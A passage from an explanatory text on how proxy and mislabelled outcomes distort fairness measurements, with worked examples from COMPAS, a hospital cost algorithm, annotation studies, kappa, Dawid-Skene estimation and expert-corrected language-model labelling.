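Fogliato and colleagues pay particular attention to α = 12%, which would give white defendants the same reoffending rate as Black defendants. Out of 1,000 white defendants, the police would have rearrested 390 and missed another 120 who reoffended, or about 24% of all white reoffenders. The table applies the formulas to the rounded rates from ProPublica's data.

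| | White, recorded | White, possible range if 12% are hidden reoffenders | White, if COMPAS flagged hidden reoffenders as often as recorded ones | Black, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 4% to 29% | 16% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 37% to 60% | 48% | 28% |
| Precision | 59% | 59% to 94% | 77% | 63% |

In the table, the two groups reoffend at the same rate, but the gaps between their false positive rates and between their false negative rates can't disappear. The false positive rate for white defendants can't rise above 29%, and their false negative rate can't fall below 37%. A popular defence of COMPAS suggests that equal reoffending would remove both gaps, because it attributes them only to different rates of reoffending.

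Under most assumptions about the hidden reoffenders, the gaps are larger than they looked. If COMPAS flagged between 23% and 52% of them, both gaps widen. If it flagged fewer than 23%, the false positive gap narrows and the false negative gap widens. If it flagged more than 52%, the reverse happens.

The similar precision that Northpointe cited could also disappear once unrecorded reoffending is counted. If COMPAS flagged hidden reoffenders as often as recorded ones, a flagged white defendant would have a 77% chance of reoffending, compared with 63% for a flagged Black defendant. Black defendants would then get the same rating as white defendants despite a lower real risk.

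The estimate that 12% of white defendants in Broward County were hidden reoffenders comes from assuming equal reoffending rates, and no survey or other outside evidence supports it for these defendants. But a much smaller percentage would change the result for calibration. COMPAS could fail a regression test if 4% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, depending on their scores, and it would fail at 7% whatever their scores were.

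Another test compares the rearrest rates of Black and white defendants at each of the ten score levels. COMPAS passed comfortably, but it would fail if just 20 white defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended without being rearrested. Since it is unlikely that they would all have the same score, Fogliato and colleagues also limited the number of hidden reoffenders at each level to a tenth of the recorded number. With that limit, 30 hidden reoffenders spread over levels 6 to 8 were enough to make COMPAS fail.

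The second dataset had the opposite problem. Fogliato and colleagues built their own risk score from records of people sentenced in Pennsylvania between 2004 and 2006. Compared with later arrests, the score overestimated white offenders' risk. But it would pass the same test if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders in the test data had reoffended without being arrested, which is only 6.9% of white reoffenders. In that case, lowering white offenders' scores to match the arrest data would make a well-calibrated score unfair to Black offenders.

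### How much label error would overturn a finding?

Fogliato and colleagues use a **sensitivity analysis**. Like Rambachan and colleagues' calculation for missing outcomes, it increases the assumed error until the finding no longer holds. The claim "the score passes the regression test if fewer than 4% of white defendants are hidden reoffenders" is more informative than "the score is calibrated" because a critic can look for evidence about the 4%.

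Deriving such formulas by hand is slow, and each new criterion or kind of error needs its own. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, hand the work to software. The user does three things:

1. Draw a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others, including how the true outcome and anything else affect the recorded label.
2. Set a limit on the error, for example that at most 5% of recorded labels differ from the true outcome.
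3. Add any other assumptions, such as that the police never arrest innocent people.

An optimisation program then searches for the lowest and highest values of the fairness measure that fit both the data and the assumptions. It needs only each person's group, recorded label and prediction. If the program stops early, the range it gives is still valid but may be wider than necessary.

Fawkes and colleagues checked the software on COMPAS, where it reproduced the ranges from Fogliato and colleagues' formulas. They then reversed the direction of the error, so that every reoffender had a record but some innocent people had one too. The software gave different ranges without requiring the user to do any new algebra.

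In a third version, they assumed that among people with the same true outcome, the errors were unrelated to their features. The range for the false negative rate shrank to a single number, and the other ranges became much narrower. The earlier example of 1,000 people shows why. The police missed a quarter of offenders regardless of the tool's prediction, so the measured true positive rate was exactly right. But the extra precision comes entirely from the assumption. If the police are more likely to catch the kinds of people the tool flags, the single number is wrong, and the output does not reveal the error.

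Fawkes and colleagues therefore warn that unrealistic assumptions can make sensitivity analysis "dangerously misleading" and create a false sense of security. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others one at a time, to see which one is responsible for the result. But too few assumptions can leave a range too wide to be useful. With 12% hidden reoffenders and no other assumptions, the chance that COMPAS ranks a random white reoffender above a random white non-reoffender could be anywhere from 51%, hardly better than a coin toss, to 84%.

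They also surveyed datasets commonly used to test fairness methods and judged that 69% had proxy labels. Using 14 datasets, they trained models to satisfy various criteria and calculated how large the real disparities could be if some labels were wrong. Small amounts of error often made a fairness result meaningless. For example, a model that satisfied equalised odds on American census data could have had the largest possible violation if up to 5% of labels were wrong and 5% of the population was missing.

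Independence was the most robust criterion, as expected, since it doesn't use labels. Predictive parity was the most fragile, and separation fell in between. This ranking describes the worst case, averaged over many datasets, so it can't replace an analysis of a particular label. In the earlier example, where the police missed only unflagged offenders, precision was the only one of the three rates that could be calculated correctly from the records.

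### Health cost as a stand-in for health need

The size of the label error in arrest data is mostly guesswork, because few datasets contain a better measure of crime. A study of American health care had a better measure of its outcome than the recorded label. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that hospitals use to choose patients for care management programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that algorithms of this type are applied to about 200 million Americans each year.

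The algorithm uses a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not race, to predict the total cost of their care in the next. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for the program. Other patients above the 55th percentile were referred to their doctor, who considered them for it. Obermeyer and colleagues had scores, costs and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, so they could test calibration against two outcomes.

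| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

For the same patients, the score was roughly calibrated when the label was cost but not when the label was illness, because Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

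The reason is that less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. They had fewer inpatient operations and specialist appointments, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers that research has found, such as transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and how doctors treat Black patients. An accurate prediction of cost reproduces the effects of these barriers.

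To estimate how this affected the program, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients of both races at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A comparison of selection rates would not have revealed the problem. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those who automatically qualified, so they qualified about 1.6 times as often as white patients. Without data on illness, the algorithm would appear to favour Black patients. Jacobs and Wallach cite Black patients' share of those who qualified as a warning sign, because Black Americans are in much worse health on average, but only a measure of health can show how far that share falls short of need.

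Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model rated as highest risk.

| Label used for training | Share who are Black | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
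| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each label is a defensible measure of who might benefit from the program, and the models' overall performance was fairly similar. But the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group nearly doubled between the first model and the last. A model trained on illness instead of cost identifies fewer of the most expensive patients, which matters if the program exists to save money. The researchers note that these programs mainly prevent medical crises and don't reduce costs across the board.

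Doctors, who had the final say on many patients, corrected little of the gap. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, but kept the same inputs and training method, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

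*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that an ordinary check of construct validity would have missed this problem and approved cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity. Whether that is right depends on how the evaluator does the check. Sicker patients cost more on average, so a single correlation across all patients looks reassuring. But Jacobs and Wallach's version of predictive validity includes comparing how ill Black and white patients are at the same predicted cost, which reveals the problem.

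The number of chronic conditions is a proxy too. A condition appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, and Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits. If they also had more undiagnosed illness, the real gap was larger than the one in the table. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings, which depend less on diagnosis, also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. Their diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia were more severe.

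### Finding a better label, or managing without one

Recent work on the same health data supports changing the label. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) compared two simple models that differed only in whether they were trained on cost or on the number of chronic conditions. Training on conditions reduced the racial gap in prediction errors by 0.47 conditions per patient, a large change when the average patient had 1.35. But among the types of patient the study examined separately, the improvement was statistically clear in only two, one of them made up largely of people with high blood pressure.

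Choosing between labels may not require much data. In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets With Subgroup Learnability* compared total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions using 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, and reported that a sample of this size was enough to identify the least biased of the three. This is useful for a hospital that can carefully examine only a small sample of its records, but it can't help if every available label has the same bias.

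If no better label exists, a developer can still choose the model's inputs carefully. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding inputs can make a model better at predicting the proxy but worse at predicting the true outcome.

Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer crimes there to build up the same record. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input will correctly predict more future arrests for this person, and so rank them as more dangerous when they are probably less so. In general, an input does harm if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the true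 outcome.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on a synthetic version of the health data by training two models to predict cost. One used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. The smaller model found more patients with at least three chronic conditions at every program size, and also enrolled more Black patients.

The crime analysis had no data on the true outcome, so it used simulated outcomes for 25,918 felony arrests. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped under some assumptions about how neighbourhood relates to crime and hurt under others. A developer who can't collect the true outcome for even a small sample therefore needs a well-supported theory of how the proxy arises.

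The amount of harm also depends on how easily a model can infer group membership. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) added label bias to several datasets and trained models on them. It found that the bias harmed equal opportunity most in datasets whose other features strongly revealed the group. On the COMPAS data, even the maximum amount of added bias made no significant difference. This is compatible with the findings of Fogliato and colleagues, who studied how wrong labels distort the test of an existing score. Wrong labels can make a fairness measurement misleading even when training on them barely changes a model's decisions.

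Such a measurement can even move in the wrong direction. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) examines models that mark out regions of a picture. The researchers deliberately damaged some of the labels and could therefore compare the measured gap between groups with the real one. When they raised the level of damage from 50% to 75% on a dataset of celebrity photographs, the measured gap in accuracy fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the real gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%. Anyone with only the damaged labels would have concluded that the model was becoming fairer.

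An algorithm can satisfy a group fairness criterion while predicting the wrong quantity. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) therefore proposes a separate test, which compares how well the algorithm's output predicts different outcomes to find out whether it tracks something other than its intended target. For example, if a score meant to measure medical need predicted spending much better than illness, its developers would have reason to reconsider the label, regardless of the fairness results. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test can only compare recorded outcomes.

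## When can human annotators supply the true label?

If no existing record measures the right outcome, an organisation can pay people to inspect each case and write down what they find. Their labels can stand in for the true outcome under three conditions:

1. There is a fact to find, and it doesn't depend on who is looking.
2. The photograph, recording or text in front of the annotators is enough to establish it.
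3. The annotators make few mistakes, and no more about one group than about another.

| Task | Is there a fact? | Can annotators see it? | Are mistakes similar across groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the animal in a photograph | Yes, if the categories don't overlap | Usually | No, rare species fare worse |
| Writing down what somebody said | Yes for the words, less so for spelling and style | Yes, if they know the dialect | No, African American English fares worse |
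| Outlining a tumour on a scan | Yes | Partly, since dense tissue can hide the edge | Doubtful for younger women |
| Deciding whether a post is abusive | Only relative to a written rule | Often not, without knowing who wrote it and to whom | Doubtful for African American English |

### Animals in photographs

Ruf and Detyniecki's example of a task for careful annotators is identifying animals in pictures, probably the easiest of the four tasks. In *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (2016), Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues asked volunteers to identify animals in 1.51 million pictures from automatic cameras in Serengeti National Park. About 27 people saw each picture, and the most common answer became its label. Experts checked a random sample of 3,829 pictures and agreed with the volunteers on 97.9% of them.

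The volunteers' accuracy varied widely between species. Pictures they labelled as giraffes always showed giraffes, but only 70% of those labelled as jackals showed jackals, and only half of those labelled as aardwolves showed aardwolves. Species that rarely appeared in the pictures generally had more errors of both kinds.

The experts couldn't name the species in 29 of the 3,829 pictures. The volunteers labelled those pictures anyway, because the website no longer had the "I don't know" button that earlier testers had overused. Experts found counting harder, agreeing only 74% of the time when several of them counted the animals in the same picture. There was a true number of wildebeest in front of the camera, but annotators couldn't always determine it from the picture.

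Annotators did much worse on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures used to train and test image classifiers. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) recruited 20 wildlife experts to check 13,450 ImageNet pictures of animals and found that 12.3% had the wrong label. The error rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles. Nearly all of the 50 pictures labelled "black-footed ferret", an endangered American species, showed something else, mostly pet ferrets indoors.

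ImageNet's original annotators were members of the public with no special training, and the pictures came from an internet search that relied on the photographers' captions. Some categories also overlap, so even careful annotators could not have chosen a single correct label for every picture. ImageNet has one category for mongooses and another for meerkats, which are a kind of mongoose, so a picture of a meerkat has two correct labels. About 12% of the wildlife categories overlap with another in this way.

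### Speech transcripts

Even when a clear recording preserves exactly what a speaker said, a listener who doesn't know the speaker's dialect may get the words wrong. American court reporters must transcribe with 95% or 98% accuracy to be certified, depending on the certifying body. In *Testifying While Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) played everyday sentences in African American English to court reporters in Philadelphia, who consistently fell short of that level. Some of their errors changed who had done what, which could matter a great deal in a trial. The certification tests don't cover nonstandard dialects, so a certificate doesn't show whether a reporter can transcribe them accurately.

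Some differences between transcripts aren't mistakes, as when one transcriber keeps every "um" and false start and another leaves them out. Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024) compared six transcripts of the same ten hours of African American English, four by people and two by software (*Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*). They warn that common accuracy measures mix stylistic choices with real errors, and that the problem is worse for dialects without a standard spelling. A speech recogniser could therefore look less accurate for one group partly because that group's transcribers followed different conventions.

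### Tumours and chest X-rays

A tumour has an edge, but a scan may not show it clearly. In breast scans, dense tissue can hide the edge from both radiologists and software, and younger women tend to have denser breasts.

Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, used scans from 1,506 patients, with each tumour outlined once by expert radiologists and once by software. They trained a model to outline tumours and scored its outlines against both versions, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for an exact match.

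| Training labels | Labels used for the test | Patients aged 40 or under | Patients aged 55 or over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' | Experts' | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Experts' | Software's | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
| Software's | Experts' | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

The software's outlines were worse for younger patients, so testing against them exaggerated the gap by 40%. Parikh and colleagues call this the "biased ruler" effect. Training on the software's outlines did more harm because it widened the real gap by 66%. Even the figure of 0.040 is reliable only if the experts outlined younger women's tumours as accurately as older women's.

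Labels for chest X-rays usually come from software that searches radiologists' written reports for the names of diseases. According to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), this software is unreliable when a report rules something out ("no evidence of pneumonia") or expresses doubt. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) had a radiologist read 1,200 reports that such software had labelled "no finding", meaning that nothing was wrong. The label was correct for only 64.1% of them.

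Label quality differed significantly by age, but not by sex or ethnicity. It was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40. The model trained on these labels also performed worst for the oldest patients, so poor labels may explain some of its apparent weakness.

With about 400 reports per ethnic group, the check could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points. It also covered only reports labelled "no finding", so it measured the precision of that label but not how many healthy patients the program labelled as ill. And because the radiologist saw only the reports, not the X-rays, the check could not reveal any disease the first doctor had overlooked.

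### Abusive posts

Whether a post is abusive is partly a matter of values, so two annotators may disagree without either being wrong. A platform can narrow the question by asking whether the post breaks a particular written rule. Even then, annotators may need more than the text to decide, since a word that is an insult from a stranger can be a greeting between friends.

The best-known evidence of group differences comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019). The paper examined two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 Twitter posts that paid online workers had labelled. A separate program estimated how likely each post was to be in African American English. This likelihood correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the smaller collection and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the larger one.

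The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. The first wrongly flagged 46% of the African American English posts that annotators had not called offensive, compared with 9% of such posts in white-aligned English. For the second, which flagged abusive posts, the rates were 26% and 4.5%. These rates take the annotators' labels as the truth, so the classifiers exaggerated the annotators' tendency to label African American English as offensive or abusive. If some African American English posts labelled offensive were harmless, the true false positive rates were probably higher. Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem, since the first classifier was right about 94% of posts in African American English and 88% of the others.

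The correlation alone doesn't prove that annotators were biased. In *Differential Parity*, Yu, Xi and Shetty (2026) point out that the posts in one dialect might really have been more offensive. They add that nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing which posts were truly offensive. But Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment that kept the posts the same. They showed 1,351 posts to new annotators and told some of them the likely dialect, or asked them to consider the author's likely race.

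| Is this African American English post offensive to anyone? | No | Maybe | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 32.3% | 25.1% | 42.5% |
| Annotators knew the likely dialect | 44.1% | 22.7% | 33.1% |
| Annotators considered the author's likely race | 41.4% | 28.4% | 30.1% |

Some of the labels therefore depended on what annotators knew about the author. This supports the first explanation, though not conclusively, because the annotators, three-quarters of whom were white, may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

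### What agreement between annotators measures

Without an independent record of the truth, annotation projects usually report how often annotators agree. Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others.

| | Second annotator: abusive | Second annotator: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: abusive | 5 | 5 |
| First annotator: harmless | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 posts. But each of them calls 10% of posts abusive, so if they had chosen those posts at random, they would still have agreed on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. **Cohen's kappa** measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

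kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 76% of the time on whether a post could offend anyone and 74% of the time on whether it offended them personally. Although these rates were close, the kappas were 0.48 and 0.30, respectively.

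Kappa is a poor tool for comparing label quality between groups, because it depends on the base rate. Suppose two annotators each correctly label 90% of abusive posts and 90% of harmless posts, and make mistakes independently. They agree on 82% of posts in any group. If half of a group's posts are abusive, kappa is 0.64. If a tenth are abusive, kappa is 0.39, even though the annotators are equally accurate in both cases.

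Kappa also can't detect mistakes that annotators share. Two people who misread a dialect in the same way have a kappa of 1 even though both are wrong. *The challenges of recognising individuals with few distinguishing features*, a study of fox photographs, likewise points out that observers can agree on which fox they are looking at and still be wrong. Yu and colleagues note that three to ten annotators per item generally give reliable labels, but that high agreement does not show that the labels are fair.

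### Estimating each annotator's error rates

A majority vote gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together, without any expert labels:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at the true labels.
2. Compare each annotator with this guess to estimate how often they catch abusive posts and how often they wrongly flag harmless ones.
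3. Use these rates to recalculate the chance that each post is abusive, giving more weight to annotators who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose that 20% of posts are abusive. One annotator catches 90% of abusive posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Two others catch 60% and wrongly flag 30%. The first calls a post abusive and the other two call it harmless. The chance of this pattern is

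abusive post: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0288

harmless post: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0196

The probability that the post is abusive is therefore 0.0288 / (0.0288 + 0.0196), or about 60%, even though the annotators voted two to one that it was harmless.

The method needs at least three annotators. Three annotators can give eight patterns of answers to a yes-or-no question. The frequencies of those patterns add up to one, so only seven of them are independent. That is just enough to work out the seven unknowns, which are the base rate and two error rates per annotator. Two annotators give only three independent frequencies, which is too few to work out five unknowns.

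The multiplication above assumes that annotators' mistakes are unrelated once the true label is fixed. This is false if all the annotators misread the same dialect, and the method then makes things worse by adding false confidence. Because the annotators agree on the misread posts, the method's first guess is wrong but matches every annotator's label, so the method counts no mistakes.

### When the annotators and the model make the same mistake

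Suppose 900 of 1,000 posts in one group are harmless and 100 are abusive. The annotators catch all 100 but also mark 90 of the harmless posts as abusive because they misread the dialect. The table compares a model that copies the annotators exactly with a model that is always right. In the table, "positive" means abusive.

| | Model that copies the annotators | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| Posts flagged | 190 | 100 |
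| True positive rate, by annotators' labels | 190/190 = 100% | 100/190 = 53% |
| False positive rate, by annotators' labels | 0/810 = 0% | 0/810 = 0% |
| Precision, by annotators' labels | 190/190 = 100% | 100/100 = 100% |
| Real true positive rate | 100/100 = 100% | 100/100 = 100% |
| Real false positive rate | 90/900 = 10% | 0/900 = 0% |
| Real precision | 100/190 = 53% | 100/100 = 100% |

Suppose the annotators make no mistakes in a second group. The copying model satisfies separation and sufficiency when measured against the annotators' labels, although it wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts in the first group and none in the second. The perfect model fails equal opportunity, because it appears to catch 53% of abusive posts in the first group and 100% in the second. A developer who tried to close that gap would teach the model to flag harmless posts.

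This is why the annotators' mistakes must be few as well as evenly spread. Suppose they wrongly flag 10% of harmless posts in both groups, but half of the second group's 1,000 posts are abusive. They mark 550 of those posts as abusive, including the 500 that are. The perfect model then appears to catch 500 out of 550, or 91%, compared with 53% in the first group, a gap of 38 points even though the annotators wrongly flagged harmless posts at the same rate in both groups.

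### Checking labels with experts

Using experts as annotators can remove the link between the annotators' mistakes and the model's, provided the experts don't make the same mistakes. For posts in African American English, the relevant experts are people who know the dialect.

It also matters which cases the experts see. Many projects save money by sending them only the cases on which annotators disagree, which is called **adjudication**. In the example above, the annotators all agreed about the 90 misread posts, so an adjudicator would never see them. Even the Serengeti study was slightly exposed to this problem. Two of its researchers settled the pictures that an expert found difficult or on which an expert and the volunteers disagreed, so they could miss a mistake that the expert and the volunteers shared.

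Leaving out disputed cases can bias a comparison between groups. *Multi-task Learning for Chest X-ray Abnormality Classification on Noisy Labels* (2019) had two more radiologists read 565 X-rays, partly to find a set on which several readers agreed. A model's score on such a set reflects its performance on the clearer cases. If one group has more unclear cases, the test leaves out more of that group's likely errors.

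Software can also look for suspicious labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* adapts confident learning, which compares the labels with a trained model's confident predictions, to estimate the size and direction of label errors without any clean labels. This is useful for deciding which labels to check first. But if the model has learned the annotators' mistake, its confident predictions will match the wrong labels, and the comparison won't reveal the error.

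The safest check is therefore a random sample from each group, including cases on which all annotators agreed. Zhang, Hofleitner and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing the Ground Truth Maturity Framework*, describe how Meta uses a "golden set", a small and expensive dataset with far fewer errors than the usual labels. Meta could, for instance, check the accuracy of users' age labels against identity documents. Asking two people to label the same account would test only whether the labels are consistent.

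Golden sets are most valuable when developers choose a model's threshold. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained models to recognise dense breast tissue on X-rays from three makes of scanner. For one make at a time, they changed the label from dense to not dense for 30% of the patients in the less extreme of two dense categories. They then set the threshold so that 10% of the images labelled not dense in a separate validation set would be false positives. The table gives the true positive rate for the make with the wrong labels, measured against the original labels.

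| Make with wrong labels | Share of all images | No wrong labels | Wrong labels in training only | Wrong labels in training and validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |

For Hologic, wrong labels in training did little harm as long as the validation labels were correct. When the validation labels were also wrong, mislabeled dense images counted as false positives if the model classified them correctly. Bringing the measured false positive rate back to 10% required a threshold so high that the model missed nearly half of the dense images. At that threshold, the actual false positive rate was only 1.2%.

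A clean validation set didn't undo the damage to the smaller groups. Most images came from Hologic scanners, so they largely determined the threshold. Scanner makes are easy for a model to tell apart, and the model had learned a different, mistaken standard for the minority make. When Stanley and colleagues instead mislabeled a random third of the images, which a model can't distinguish from the rest, clean validation labels removed almost all the damage.

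### How Facebook tested its labellers

A company that has expert labels can compare its annotators' false positive and false negative rates in each group. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes why a team at Facebook chose a different comparison. In its example, ordinary labellers apply a policy against bullying to all the posts, and an expert applies it to a subset.

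Error rates can mislead because they depend on how many cases are easy. Nobody takes "Happy birthday!" for bullying, but every such post goes into the denominator of the false positive rate. Suppose two groups each write 1,000 harmless posts, and labellers wrongly flag a fifth of the borderline ones and none of the others. If 100 of group A's posts and 400 of group B's are borderline, the false positive rate is 2% for A and 8% for B, although the labellers applied the same standard to both. This is the same infra-marginality problem as with the lending score, except that here people make the decisions.

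Bakalar and colleagues therefore estimate the labellers' standard as an **implied threshold**, the chance that a post breaks the rules when a labeller is just barely willing to flag it. A labeller who flags posts with a 10% chance of being bullying is stricter than one who flags only those with at least a 50% chance. If a given mistake does the same harm whoever it affects, the threshold should be the same for every group.

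A model's threshold is easy to find because each post has a score. Labellers give only a yes or a no, so the team borrowed **signal detection theory**, which psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s to study tasks such as reading radar screens. The theory supposes that a labeller forms an impression of how bad a post is and flags it if the impression is strong enough. Impressions of harmless posts follow a bell curve centred on 0, and impressions of posts that break the rules follow one of the same width centred on d. The labeller's cut-off t and the separation d come from the error rates:

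t = Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate)

d = t − Φ⁻¹(false negative rate)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the standard bell curve into a position on it. If p is the share of the group's posts that break the rules, then

implied threshold = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)/p × exp(d²/2 − t × d))

Suppose that 20% of posts in group A and 5% of posts in group B break the rules. In the middle column of the table, labellers have the same error rates for group B as for group A, while in the last column they have the same implied threshold.

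| | Group A | Group B, same error rates | Group B, same standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 46% |
| Implied threshold | 29% | 8% | 29% |

Labellers whose error rates are equal across the two groups are much stricter with group B. They flag its posts at an 8% chance of bullying, but flag group A's only at 29%. If they apply the same threshold to both groups, the error rates differ a lot. Bakalar and colleagues conclude that equalising error rates would usually mean treating bullying as less serious when it comes from the group that does more of it.

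The argument assumes equal costs. That is a value judgement, which Bakalar and colleagues say a platform should make openly. A group that already suffers from wrongful removals might have a good claim to a more lenient threshold. The model can also be wrong about how people judge posts. It cannot represent a set of posts in which some are obviously fine, some obviously bullying and the rest ambiguous.

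A small separation d means that labellers have trouble telling the two kinds of post apart in that group. Facebook's *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better* (2021), which describes the company's software for these tests, treats this mainly as a sign that the posts are difficult. But it could also mean that the labellers don't understand the dialect or rush. A company that looked only at the implied threshold could miss a serious problem like this.

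The test also assumes that the experts' labels are true. If the experts misread the dialect as the labellers do, the results will look normal despite the errors. The expert sample must also be large enough, with about 430 harmless posts from each group to detect a difference between false positive rates of 10% and 5%, by the formula given earlier for true positive rates.

### Language models as annotators

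Language models can now label text and transcribe speech far more cheaply than people can, so software produces many of the labels that look like human annotation. The same three conditions apply to these labels. *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English* (Walker, 2026) tested private transcription services used by American lawyers and courts, some of which rely on people and some on AI. Both kinds made more mistakes with Black English than with standard American English, and the mistakes often changed or hid the meaning in ways that mattered legally.

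Switching from people to AI therefore doesn't guarantee that errors will be spread evenly across groups, and it can make shared errors more likely. A model trained on human labels may reproduce the annotators' misreadings, and two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. If a company uses one language model to label posts and a related one to moderate them, the moderation model comes close to the copying model in the earlier example. Running the labelling model many times and taking a majority vote reduces random variation but doesn't correct systematic mistakes.

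A small expert sample can correct this without giving up the cheap labels. The language model labels everything, experts label a random sample, and the difference between them in the sample becomes a correction:

estimate = average of the model's labels for all posts + average of (expert label − model label) in the sample

Statisticians call methods of this kind **prediction-powered inference**. The estimate is right on average however inaccurate the language model is, as long as the sample is random and the experts label it correctly. The semi-supervised fairness audits mentioned earlier use a related idea.

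Suppose a moderation system flags 1,900 of 10,000 posts from the group whose dialect the annotators misread, and a language model that misreads the dialect in the same way labels the same 1,900 as abusive. By the language model's labels, the system's false positive rate is zero. Experts then read 500 of the 10,000 posts, chosen at random, and find 45 harmless posts that both the system and the language model marked as abusive. They find no other mistakes.

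| | By the language model's labels | Correction from the experts | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts, as a share of all posts | 81% | + 45/500 = 9 points | 90% |
| Harmless posts that the system flagged, as a share of all posts | 0% | + 45/500 = 9 points | 9% |
| False positive rate | 0/81 = 0% | | 9/90 = 10% |

The corrected rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The auditor has to calculate the correction separately for each group. If an equally large second group had no labelling errors, a single correction for everybody would add 4.5 points to both groups, which is half of what the first group needs and 4.5 points too many for the second.

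The language model's labels help more when they are more accurate. Suppose the auditor wants to estimate what share of the 10,000 posts is abusive, and the true share is 10%. With 500 expert labels alone, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. Adding labels from the language model above, which mislabels about 9% of posts, reduces it only to about 2.4. A model that mislabeled about 2% of posts would reduce it to about 1.2, which would otherwise take more than four times as many expert labels. A language model that is accurate for most groups but poor for one therefore saves the least expert work on that group.

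## What can be tested when no true answer exists?

Experts can correct labels only if a correct answer exists. Sometimes none does, often because the label is a past decision. For example, an employer's hiring records, even if perfectly accurate, don't show whom it should have hired.

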